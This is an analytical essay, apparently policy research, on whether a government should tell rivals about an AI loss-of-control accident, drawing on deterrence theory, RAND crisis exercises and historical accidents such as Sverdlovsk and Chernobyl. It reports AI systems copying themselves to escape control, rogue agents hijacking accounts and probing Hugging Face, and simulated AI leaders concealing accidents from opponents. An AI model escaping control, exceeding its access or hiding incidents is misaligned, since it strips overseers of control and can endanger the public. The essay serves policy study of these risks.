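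On that test, a rival would probably believe an admission that a model had escaped, since few governments would invent something so embarrassing. It would have less reason to believe that engineers had deleted every copy and closed the project, because a government that had done neither could easily say the same. The rival could accept the admission, discount the reassurance, and end up at the 0.24 in the example. More burdensome steps have a better chance of being believed, such as idling a data center for months where satellites can see it, or letting in foreign inspectors. Fearon also mentions leaders who stake their reputation at home on a statement, so that they suffer politically if it proves false. In his account, even costly signals do not remove the risk of war, and some increase it.

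He attributes preventive war to a commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely offer not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to the offer later. The LessWrong post applies this to superintelligence, arguing that a country with a decisive advantage could ignore every treaty it had signed. The post gives a country that builds superintelligence alone a more than 50 percent chance of gaining such an advantage. An accident gives a rival another reason for doubt, because even a government that intends to keep its word cannot promise good behavior from a system that its own engineers failed to control.

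### Acting on incomplete evidence

Rivals may also attack when they know little. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models states that can change the balance of power by investing in their military. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of preventive war deters large and rapid shifts in power. If they cannot, a state may be tempted to build in secret until it is too late for rivals to stop it. Its rivals know this and may strike without conclusive evidence, so they may attack a state that is building nothing.

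This argument mainly supports openness that begins before any accident. A rival that already knows roughly what a project is doing can interpret news of an escape in that context, while a rival watching a secret project has one alarming report and little to compare it with. The analogy between accidents and military investment is also imperfect, because nobody decides to have an accident. A threat can deter a deliberate investment, but with accidents it can deter only the haste and carelessness that lead to them, and it discourages the government from admitting an accident afterward.

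*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary on MAIM, describes two kinds of mistake a state can make. In a false positive, it sees a threat that is not there. The United States might notice China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a dash to superintelligence, and sabotage the project. In a false negative, a state misses a real threat, such as a powerful new model architecture that its spies fail to notice.

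Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. Chips, computing power and data centers are relatively easy to watch but may be poor guides to progress, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 when its cheaply developed R1 model surprised American policymakers. A breakthrough may come faster than intelligence services can react. The research is spread over many laboratories and sites. The spying needed to follow it can provoke a rival, especially since a spy who can monitor a project can also steal from it. A frightened government may feel it cannot wait for better information. Arnold argues that if each side suspects the other would attack out of the same fear, each has a reason to move first.

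An accident report could prevent a false positive. Suppose that after the two-day escape the company cuts its main data center off from the internet and recalls its engineers overnight. To a foreign intelligence service, this might look like the start of a secret project, and a short explanation could be less alarming. But Arnold also expects states to spread false information that understates their progress, and a rival with the same expectation might suspect that the accident was invented to make a thriving project look troubled. A vague disclosure is especially likely to raise this suspicion because it gives the rival nothing to check.

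### When silence gives the accident away

A government that says nothing may still reveal something if its rival expects it to speak. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, explained why in 1981. They considered sellers who can prove how good their product is but do not have to. If buyers took silence as a sign of average quality, every seller with a better product would speak up. Silence would then suggest below-average quality, so the best of the remaining sellers would speak up too, and so on until only the worst had any reason to keep quiet.

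The same argument applies to accident records. Suppose a country's record is rated from 0 for a clean one to 4 for the worst, all ratings are equally likely, and the government can prove its rating. A rival that hears nothing assumes the average, which is 2. Governments with a 0 or a 1 publish their records to show they are better than that. The silent ones now have a 2, a 3 or a 4, which average 3, so those with a 2 publish as well. The average among the silent governments rises to 3.5, and those with a 3 publish. In the end, a rival can read silence as a 4, and a government with the worst record gains nothing by hiding it.

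This unraveling fails if the rival is not sure that the government has anything to report. Ronald Dye showed this for company managers and their investors in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In the example, suppose there is an even chance that a government does not know its own record. Governments that know they have a 3 or a 4 can now keep quiet and pass for ones that don't know. The rival estimates the average severity among silent governments at about 2.4, which is lower than what either of them is hiding.

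AI accidents today are much closer to Dye's case. RAND found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs, and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. A government could easily have had an accident without recognizing it. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, a co-author of a report on the subject, told IST that people often dismiss such behavior in commercial systems as "glitches". A government also cannot easily prove that it has had no accident, so even one with a clean record has trouble setting itself apart. The unraveling also requires that disclosure carry almost no risk, which is not true for a government that fears an attack.

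Silence reveals more once the rival has reason to think the government knows about an accident. A law requiring developers to notify their own government within 24 hours, like the one described earlier, would help officials respond, but they could no longer credibly claim not to know. Silence also reveals more when a large data center suddenly goes offline, or when a rival asks a direct question and gets no answer.

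A government that habitually reports accidents gives a rival some reassurance in years when it reports nothing. In the numerical example, 875 of the 1,000 projects disclose nothing, and 20 of those are dangerous. If the rival trusts the government to report, it responds to silence by lowering its estimate of the probability that a project is dangerous from 0.05 to about 0.023. If the government never reports anything, the estimate stays at 0.05. But the government has to establish the habit before it has something serious to hide.

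### If the rival finds out anyway

An AI accident kept secret may still become known. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists, including experts in cybersecurity, AI safety and nonproliferation intelligence, about whether people outside the AI companies could detect a loss of control from public information. The paper suggests that outsiders could spot some events from conversation logs that users share, from internet records that show a system making unexpected connections, or from differences between what a system reports and what it does. But it concludes that outsiders cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence from open sources alone.

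They rate the feasibility of detecting a system that copies itself, as in the two-day escape, as low without special access to private data and high if regulators can require that access. Systems that run on their owners' hardware leave fewer traces than those in the cloud. These ratings apply to people with no secret sources. An intelligence service can also use intercepted messages and informants, so a government hiding an accident should expect a major rival to be more likely to detect it than the ratings suggest.

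The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face came to light in stages. According to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), researchers who later reviewed the activity found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, nearly two months before the July breach. Even after a public admission, outsiders may discover details of an accident that the first accounts left out.

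Staying silent is safer than disclosing an accident only if the chance that a rival discovers it, multiplied by the chance that the rival then attacks, is lower than the chance of an attack after disclosure. The officials in the first section calculated a one-in-eight chance of an attack after disclosure. If the rival has even odds of discovering a concealed accident, silence is safer only if the chance that it would then attack is below one in four.

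A rival may treat the concealment itself as evidence that the project is dangerous. If the accident alone would raise the rival's estimate to 0.24, as before, and the rival thinks dangerous projects are twice as likely as safe ones to hide accidents, the estimate rises to about 0.39. A verified shutdown would lower it to 0.19, barely under the threshold, and the rival would be less ready to accept any assurance from a government that had just deceived it. Hendrycks and Khoja already treat refusing to be transparent as a sign of hostile intent.

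Concealing an accident is weaker evidence of hostility than it seems, because careful governments have reason to hide accidents too. If everyone fears being attacked, dangerous and safe projects hide accidents equally often, and a rival can't use concealment to tell them apart. A rival that understood this would not treat secrecy as a sign of hostility. Officials may not reason this way in a crisis, since people readily attribute an opponent's behavior to its intentions and overlook its circumstances.

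*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports some evidence on this point from AI models playing national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. In 18 of 21 games, on 46 turns in total, a player's move was turned into an accidental escalation, and only that player was told. The models were prompted to consider disclosing the accident, but none ever told its opponent. Models on the other side tended to read such moves as deliberate. This is poor evidence about human officials, who have advisers, hotlines and more to lose. It does show that an accident can be followed by silence and a hostile interpretation without any player wanting a war.

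### A runaway system mistaken for an attack

Silence is most dangerous when the system has reached the rival's own networks. The rival then knows it is under attack but not who is responsible, and the most obvious suspect may be the country that lost control.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes crisis exercises in which RAND researchers explored this problem. In four sessions, groups that included current and former US officials role-played a meeting of the president's top national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, water systems and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was behind them. In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out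 the attack and were still spreading.

The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could do both. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favor more aggressive responses. They agreed on a few measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. They also asked for ways to trace an AI agent to its owner and to tell an accident from an attack.

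No government in the exercise knew the system was its own. One that did could have told the players what they most wanted to know a week before they found out. The players were all advising the American side and had only two hours, so their choices are a weak guide to what a real government would do. But mobilizing against China and cooperating with it are incompatible whether or not a real government would choose as the players did.

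A smaller version of the week of uncertainty occurred in July 2026, in the five days between Hugging Face's announcement of an intrusion and OpenAI's admission that its models were behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion only to an autonomous AI agent system. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Its chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. Two companies with a shared interest in AI research could settle the question of intent this way, but two governments that already suspected each other would have found it harder, especially if people had died.

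Specialists disagree about whether attribution will get easier. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that confident attribution may become impossible with AI, unlike with nuclear weapons, where satellites that detect launches and laboratories that analyze fallout leave an attacker little hope of escaping blame. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives arguments on both sides. Attackers who all use similar AI would be harder to tell apart, would leave fewer human traces, and could more easily pose as somebody else. But AI could help investigators make sense of scattered evidence, and an attacker's own version of a model might have characteristics that identify it.

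Hiding a runaway system is risky for a government whether or not a rival can trace the system. A rival that can't may blame the government for a deliberate attack, or blame a third country and start a different crisis. Even if the rival traces the system to the company that built it, it will have to decide whether the company's government released the system on purpose.

At that point the government can still explain that the system escaped, but its rival has much less reason to believe it, because a state that had launched the attack would also want to blame a rogue AI. The same admission is much easier to believe if the government makes it before the system does any damage abroad, because an attacker would have no reason to warn its target.

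## Whether a rival could and would attack

Even a rival that believes the news of an accident and finds it alarming needs an attack that would work and whose consequences it is willing to accept. The numerical example above assumed that an attack would halve the danger and leave the attacker 10 units worse off. Nobody knows the real figures, and much of the argument over MAIM is about them. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states can already disable one another's AI projects. Their critics mostly think that an attack quiet enough to be safe for the attacker would barely slow a project, while one strong enough to stop it might start a war.

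### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe the possible attacks as an escalation ladder, from least to most severe. It starts with espionage to learn what a rival's project is doing. Covert sabotage comes next, such as tampering that degrades a training run, followed by open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers or their power supply, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Oscar Delaney's IAPS essay on deterrence gives a longer list of steps that China might take against American projects, including assassinations of AI researchers and ending with nuclear weapons. He thinks the harsher steps are much less likely than the milder ones.

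Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, gives two reasons for escalating in steps. Each step leaves the other side a chance to back down, and an attacker who is unsure whether a mild attack will work has to try it before deciding whether to go further. Hendrycks and Khoja add that an early attack can show the other government that it has crossed a line.

That message gets through only if the victim knows it was attacked, and after an accident, engineers will tend to blame the model for whatever goes wrong next. An attacker could claim responsibility but would then lose the protection of secrecy.

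Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands exist to spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and need little excuse to do either. States probably do both to rivals' AI projects already, so a government that discloses an accident should assume that foreign spies were already watching the project and that somebody may have a plan to disrupt it. The disclosure could affect whether and when a rival uses such a plan.

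### Whether an attack would stop the project

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that developers cannot protect their data centers in the near term. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax enough for a well-resourced state to get in. The supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. A developer could work on these weaknesses, but the time and effort would put it behind its competitors. Delaney adds that an attacker might plant hidden flaws in a model, or just claim that it had, and leave the owner afraid to use the model for anything sensitive.

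Abecassis doubts that any of this would do more than slow a project down. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could then return to the last good saved copy. Suppose a training run takes 90 days, the developer saves its progress every day, and the tampering goes unnoticed for ten days. The developer would lose those ten days and the time it takes to find the cause.

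Physical damage takes longer to repair, but Abecassis doubts an attacker could destroy enough hardware. He notes that even Stuxnet, a successful attack, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. AI chips sit in many places, differ physically and belong to different organizations, and their operators could cut the power once they saw an attack spreading. If an attacker destroyed 11 percent of the chips in the 90-day run and the rest could share the work evenly, the run would take 101 days. To add six months, the attacker would have to destroy two-thirds of the chips, and the owner would have to find no replacements. Abecassis thinks missiles and drones would also struggle to reach enough of the hardware.

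Hendrycks and Khoja mainly answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. A state determined to build superintelligence would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If rivals tied their harshest threats to the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, the state might choose safer ones. This argument is reasonable for a race that lasts years, but it helps less with an accident. A rival that fears another escape gains little from a ten-day delay unless the developer uses the time to fix the problem.

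Another difficulty, according to Wildeford and Delaney, is that owners can rebuild a data center or move the training to another one. Each building also matters less as developers learn to spread training over many sites, and a military project might use hardened sites. In his later essay, Delaney concedes that computing power is still very centralized and fairly easy to sabotage, and that protecting it would delay the leader, which could let others catch up.

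The most skeptical view of physical attack comes from RAND. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarizes a March 2025 commentary he published with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja describe far fewer targets, a few enormous buildings that nobody can hide.

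How many sites a rival must attack depends on its goal. Interrupting one training run might take one attack on one site, but preventing a country from ever repeating the run means reaching every site to which the work could move. After the two-day escape, a rival would be trying to prevent a repeat, the harder task. The saved copies, which make it easy to recover from sabotage, would also let the company restart the model that escaped.

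### Whether a rival would take the risk

In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller says the AI race would bring more war only if leaders had a new motive for using force and deterrence failed, meaning that they decided force was a good idea despite the likely consequences. An accident might give leaders a motive, but it would not remove the consequences.

Wildeford and Delaney regard those consequences as the biggest problem with the threat of sabotage. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China would have to consider that possibility before launching a cyberattack on an American data center, and even more so before firing a missile at one. Its leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war.

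Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American position, but to show that a vague red line can deter. If fear of nuclear retaliation has protected the American power grid, however, it should also protect American data centers, and the more a maiming attack resembled an attack on the grid, the stronger that protection would be. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, but this concerns the saboteur and doesn't settle how the victim would respond. Their better answer is that a state facing permanent domination would accept risks it would normally refuse. That applies to a government about to lose everything, but not to one that has just heard about a model that escaped for two days and is now gone.

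An attacker could try to avoid retaliation by hiding its role. Mueller thinks that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but that a state might be able to hide or deny smaller attacks. He adds that these may also achieve less. An attacker therefore usually has to choose between avoiding retaliation and doing serious damage. Mueller also observes that when an attack carries almost no risk, the attacker has little reason to hold back even if success is unlikely. For a government deciding whether to admit an accident, quiet sabotage is therefore a much more realistic worry than missiles. It would probably do limited damage, but threats of retaliation would do little to prevent it, because the saboteur would expect to go undetected.

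Threats to respond in kind may also fail against a country that is behind. Mueller compares a state losing the AI race to a chess player who might happily give up a rook to take the opponent's queen. If the United States and China each destroyed half of the other's AI industry, the country with less to lose might count that as a gain. To deter it, the other country would have to threaten something worse than an equal loss, and the country that is behind might doubt that threat.

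Some rivals would rather have the project continue. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then copy it and put it to better use. If so, sabotage would damage something they hoped to steal, and espionage would make more sense. A government copying another country's models would also have a strong interest in learning how they fail, since its copies could fail in the same way. It might see disclosure more as free technical advice than as grounds for an attack.

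Scholars also disagree about how much a rival should fear falling behind. James Fearon, whose theory of war appeared earlier, argues in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that advanced AI will not free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Even a state with a huge lead could not safely invade a nuclear power whose forces were properly configured. If he is right, fear of conquest gives China and the United States less reason to attack each other's AI projects. His argument does not reduce the danger of a runaway system, though, and he is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction. Great powers share that danger, and he thinks they might cooperate against it.

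Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so that no single moment would give one country total dominance. He says neither American nor Chinese officials seem to be thinking in terms of a sudden, decisive loss, but he accepts that this could change if a sharp threshold appeared. An accident involving an unexpectedly capable model could look like that threshold to people who had not expected one.

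With Rehman and Mueller, Mazarr also warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's research almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race itself and say that clearer threats and better inspection would reduce the danger. Their answer depends on those improvements coming before the accident. If a government had to report an escape when rivals were already preparing sabotage and there was no agreement on inspections, it would be in the situation both sides consider dangerous.

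### Attacks on data centers so far

Iran broke the custom against missile strikes on data centers in March 2026, when it hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf during wartime. Its reported grievance was the military use of cloud services, which is unrelated to an AI accident or a race to superintelligence.

Mueller had expected attacks of this kind. He noted in 2025 that AI facilities could be attacked in wars that began for other reasons, such as one over Taiwan, because they contribute to an enemy's military and economic strength. Delaney thinks that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. In such a war, the attacker has already accepted most of the losses and risks of fighting. The Iranian case is therefore weak evidence about whether a government at peace would bomb a data center after hearing of an accident, but it does suggest that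 disclosing an accident would be much riskier during a war or when war seems close.

Covert sabotage might never become public, so the lack of a known case does not show that nobody has tried it.

### Delaney's estimate

In December 2025 Delaney put numbers on the MAIM argument. He treated the United States as the leader in AI and China as the possible attacker, and split the argument into three claims:

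1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Losing nearly all its power would mean that the Communist Party falls or that China stops being a great power. Delaney puts this at 70 percent.
2. If so, China will attack American AI projects and set them back by at least six months. He gives this 60 percent.
3. If both of those hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He gives this 60 percent too.

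Multiplying the three probabilities (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about a 25 percent chance that threats or attacks slow AI by at least six months. Delaney says these probabilities are his personal judgments. He supports the second claim with the commitment problem described earlier, which would leave China unable to trust American promises of restraint. His reasons for doubting it are China's fear of escalation, its hope of catching up, and the radical change in foreign policy that an attack would require. The third claim depends partly on American politics. Voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, but hawks might call any concession weakness. The United States might also think China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

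The 25 percent includes the chance that the United States gives way, which has nothing to do with whether China attacks, so it is not the chance of an attack after a disclosure. The first two claims alone give a 42 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6) of a damaging Chinese campaign. That figure covers the entire race to superintelligence, whether or not any accident happens, and it omits sabotage too weak to cause a six-month delay.

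A government deciding whether to disclose an accident needs to know how much disclosure would add to the danger. Delaney gives no time span, but suppose the 42 percent applied to a ten-year race with the same risk in every month. The chance of a campaign beginning in any given month would be about 0.45 percent. If news of an accident raised that chance tenfold for a month, it would be 4.5 percent, well below the officials' estimate of one in eight in the first section. The comparison is rough because the tenfold increase is a guess and the officials were counting any attack, including the quiet sabotage that Delaney leaves out.

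Delaney expects China to fear American superintelligence partly because the system might escape American control and disempower both countries, and an admitted escape would make that look more likely. But an accident might also make it easier for the United States to slow down without being attacked. Delaney remarks that Washington could avoid appearing to give in to threats by saying that it was holding back because of its own safety worries. That explanation would be credible from a government that had just disclosed a near-catastrophe.

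### Models and simulated crises

Game theory offers a reason to expect sabotage even if both countries would do better without it. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* first models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. In this model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. The paper then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

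The payoffs below are invented but have the same structure. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B holds back | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| **A sabotages** | 12, 2 | 5, 5 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by sabotaging and 10 by holding back. If B sabotages, A gets 5 by sabotaging too and only 2 by holding back. A therefore sabotages in either case, and so does B, which leaves each with 5 when both could have had 10.

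The RAND author also extends the model to dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI. In the example, suppose that each act of sabotage makes a catastrophe more likely and so lowers both countries' payoffs by h units. If B holds back, A gets 12 − h by sabotaging and 10 by holding back, so holding back is better once h is above 2. If B sabotages, A gets 5 − 2h by sabotaging too and 2 − h by holding back, so holding back is better once h is above 3. When h is above 3, neither country has a reason to sabotage. When h is between 2 and 3, each will hold back if it expects the other to.

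Hendrycks and Khoja would say that sabotaging a reckless project before it loses control makes catastrophe less likely, which would make h negative and sabotage even more attractive. After a system has escaped, sabotage that interferes with containment would make h positive. Two governments could therefore have good reason to threaten each other before an accident but leave each other alone during one.

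Players in tabletop exercises of the AI race also tend toward sabotage. Abecassis describes two exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which the American and Chinese sides commonly used covert methods against each other's AI projects. Both sides still made progress, but more slowly. He had not yet seen unrestricted spying, cyberwarfare or even physical strikes halt AI development, though he concedes that his sample is small. He mentions no case in which one side disclosed an accident to the other.

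*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about a rival developing artificial general intelligence. Players who thought the technology would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Officials with that belief might give a disclosure of an AI accident less careful scrutiny than the usual process would.

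RAND's sessions about a cyberattack by runaway AI agents, described in the previous section, are the closest exercises to a disclosed accident. Smith and colleagues ran them with 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former US officials and the rest analysts. All four groups said that an existing back channel with China on runaway AI would have helped. They also worried that China or another state would exploit the emergency, and asked for ways to deter this. A government that discloses an accident might therefore have more to fear from a rival exploiting its distraction elsewhere than from an attack on its data centers.

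No government in that scenario admitted losing control of the agents, and the AI players in the nuclear-crisis simulations mentioned earlier kept their accidents secret. None of these exercises shows how officials respond when a rival calls to admit that one of its systems has escaped. RAND could test this by adding such a call to its scenario and comparing the advice of groups that receive it with that of groups that don't.

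### Attacking while the victim is containing a system

As noted earlier, while a system is still at large, attacking its owner makes sense only if the system depends on machines that the owner cannot or will not switch off. After the two-day escape, the copies have been deleted, so an attack could only prevent a restart. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that threats of sabotage might not deter a determined state, because giving up its program would be about as bad for it as having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this argument and reply that threats can still shape how the state proceeds. By the same reasoning, if a company has already stopped its project after an accident, it has already suffered most of the loss that an attacker could inflict, and an attack would gain the rival little beyond the destruction of some chips.

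If copies of the AI are still spreading, an attack on the developer would probably make matters worse for everyone, including the attacker. In the RAND sessions, players facing runaway agents wanted to capture and study copies of the AI, and thought the government might need to partner quickly with AI companies to do it. Some players in every session expected to need AI for defense, and wanted plans for keeping AI research going during a cyberattack. A rival that disabled the developer's data center could destroy the records needed to recognize the copies and the computers defenders would use to hunt for them.

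Quiet sabotage would do a different kind of harm by confusing the investigation. Engineers tracing an escaped model have to work out which changes to their systems the model made. If a foreign service has been making changes too, the engineers may spend time on the wrong ones, or mistake some of the intruder's changes for the model's and conclude that they have found everything the model did. Even a false claim of sabotage, which Delaney mentions as a way to undermine trust in a model, could delay them by days. The developer might also be tempted to blame its own mistakes on foreign interference.

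The attacker also takes a risk. A foreign service inside the victim's networks during an emergency may get the blame for everything the runaway system does there, including any deaths. A cautious government therefore has reason to pull its hackers back, or at least to stop them from changing anything, but it can do so only if somebody tells it about the accident.

A response to the AI system could also look like an attack on a state. The RAND players' ideas for fighting the agents ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over an area. If the data center were in another country, its government might be unable to tell an operation against the AI from a maiming attack. Early disclosure would allow the two governments to agree on who would shut down what.

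### Resilience in place of threats

Researchers at RAND have proposed protecting AI projects instead of relying on threats to sabotage them. Frelinger and Mueller base their version, "AGI Rideout," on developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and keep working, and to develop ways of countering the new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries. They present this as a way to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, not as a plan for winning the race or slowing it down.

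Under Mazarr's proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He also calls for better intelligence, including ways to detect a loss of control and to attribute attacks, and for continued US investment in AI, so that the country never falls far enough behind to act out of desperation. The centerpiece is resilience, which means dispersing, concealing and defending AI facilities, and preparing the rest of society for AI-related harm through stronger infrastructure, better cybersecurity and plans for disaster recovery.

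Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. He thinks nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, so he wants to make first strikes on AI pointless rather than routine. He expects AI to cause a growing number of separate emergencies, including loss-of-control events, that great powers could not solve by attacking each other's data centers. Another RAND paper makes a related argument to governments that care mainly about competition. As damaging AI incidents become more common, a country that handles them well may gain an advantage over its rivals.

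The promise not to attack would be the most direct help to a government with an accident to report. Mazarr admits that the United States and China trust each other too little for such promises to settle the matter, and he does not say whether his proposed promise would still apply after one side lost control of a system. A useful version would explicitly cover accidents, since the temptation to break it would be strongest then. Resilience does not depend on trust, because if an attack would achieve little, a government can admit to an accident without relying on its rival's restraint.

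Protection has drawbacks. Mueller notes that companies may resist measures that make them less efficient, and that a defender has to cover many weak points while an attacker needs only one. He adds that a country cannot both protect its projects as well as possible and leave them vulnerable enough to reassure a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja favor leaving them vulnerable, and advise against protecting AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. They expect a race between opaque, hardened projects to end in panic. A well-protected project would also be harder to stop if it really were reckless and its government refused to act.

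The two policies also affect how likely accidents are and how they are handled. Delaney says that someone who preferred MAIM might advise against the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see into projects and sabotage them with cyberattacks rather than missiles. But defenses that keep spies from stealing a model probably also make it harder for the model to escape. Of the measures Mazarr recommends, dispersal and concealment could make an escaped model harder to find, because engineers would have to search more machines, some of them at sites few people knew about. Backup power, secure communications and tested recovery plans do not have this drawback, and they would be useful in an emergency caused by either a foreign attack or the country's own AI.

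## What followed when states disclosed or hid dangerous events

None of the crisis exercises included a government admitting that it had lost control of something dangerous. Real governments have made such admissions, and no known preventive attack has followed one. States that attacked another state's projects in peacetime usually did so because they believed a hostile government was building a weapon. This pattern would be reassuring for a government with an AI accident to report, but there are too few cases to rely on it.

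### Accidents that governments hid or admitted

The closest historical parallel to a hidden AI accident is the anthrax leak of April 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city now called Yekaterinburg. A military laboratory released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Telling the truth would have meant admitting that they were making anthrax weapons in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had ratified four years earlier.

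Reports from émigrés reached the Western press within months, and in March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviet government repeated the meat story, and some American scientists found it plausible. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

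The United States spent the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty but did not attack the laboratory, even though it suspected what the Soviet Union was hiding. A government would face the same dilemma as the Soviet Union if an AI accident happened during a project it had promised not to run, such as a training run above a treaty limit. Admitting the accident would mean admitting the project, which would be the more dangerous admission.

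The Soviet government also tried to keep quiet about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on April 26, 1986. Two days later, monitors at the Forsmark plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometers away, detected radioactive contamination. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow about it, and that evening Soviet television broadcast a short statement. Western governments criticized the delay, demanded information and offered help. An American news agency, which had little official information, reported 2,000 deaths, when the immediate toll was about 30. In August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a long and unusually frank account, although they played down flaws in the reactor's design.

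An escaped AI model, like fallout from Chernobyl, can turn up in another country before the country it came from has said anything. But rivals learned nothing alarming about Soviet military power from the reactor accident, so Chernobyl doesn't show how a rival would react to news of an unexpectedly capable AI.

The false alarm of November 9, 1979, came closer to causing a war. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles. Newspapers soon reported the false alarm.

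After American warning computers falsely reported a Soviet missile attack in November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to President Jimmy Carter that the error had been extremely dangerous and that there should be no mistakes in such matters. The American reply dismissed his letter as inaccurate, and a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms the following June. The Soviet Union responded to the near-catastrophe with a letter, although it had every reason to fear another one. However, it could not have attacked the warning system without risking the nuclear war it feared.

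In two other cases, a machine crossed a border after its owner lost control of it. In late 1977 the Soviet Union lost control of Cosmos 954, a spy satellite that carried a small nuclear reactor. American trackers saw it losing altitude, and when the White House asked, Moscow confirmed privately that the satellite was out of control. It broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. Canada billed the Soviet Union about 6 million Canadian dollars and accepted 3 million.

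On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that crashed in Pakistan without killing anyone. Pakistan announced the incident the next day, and India admitted a technical malfunction the day after that. The two countries have fought several wars, and both have nuclear weapons. Pakistan protested the lack of warning and demanded a joint investigation, which India refused, but Pakistan did not retaliate. India later dismissed three officers. Of these cases, this one most resembles the two-day escape, because a hostile neighbor had to decide whether to believe that the launch was an accident.

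In each of these cases except Sverdlovsk, the government spoke after someone else had noticed the event or the press had reported it. The Soviet Union was more forthcoming in October 1986, about five months after Chernobyl, when an explosion crippled its missile submarine K-219 off Bermuda. Moscow told the United States within about a day, and Washington offered help. American patrol planes would probably have found the damaged submarine on the surface anyway.

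### Strikes on Iraq, Syria and other nuclear programs

Suspected weapons programs have fared worse. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most were during wars. The two best-known exceptions are Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

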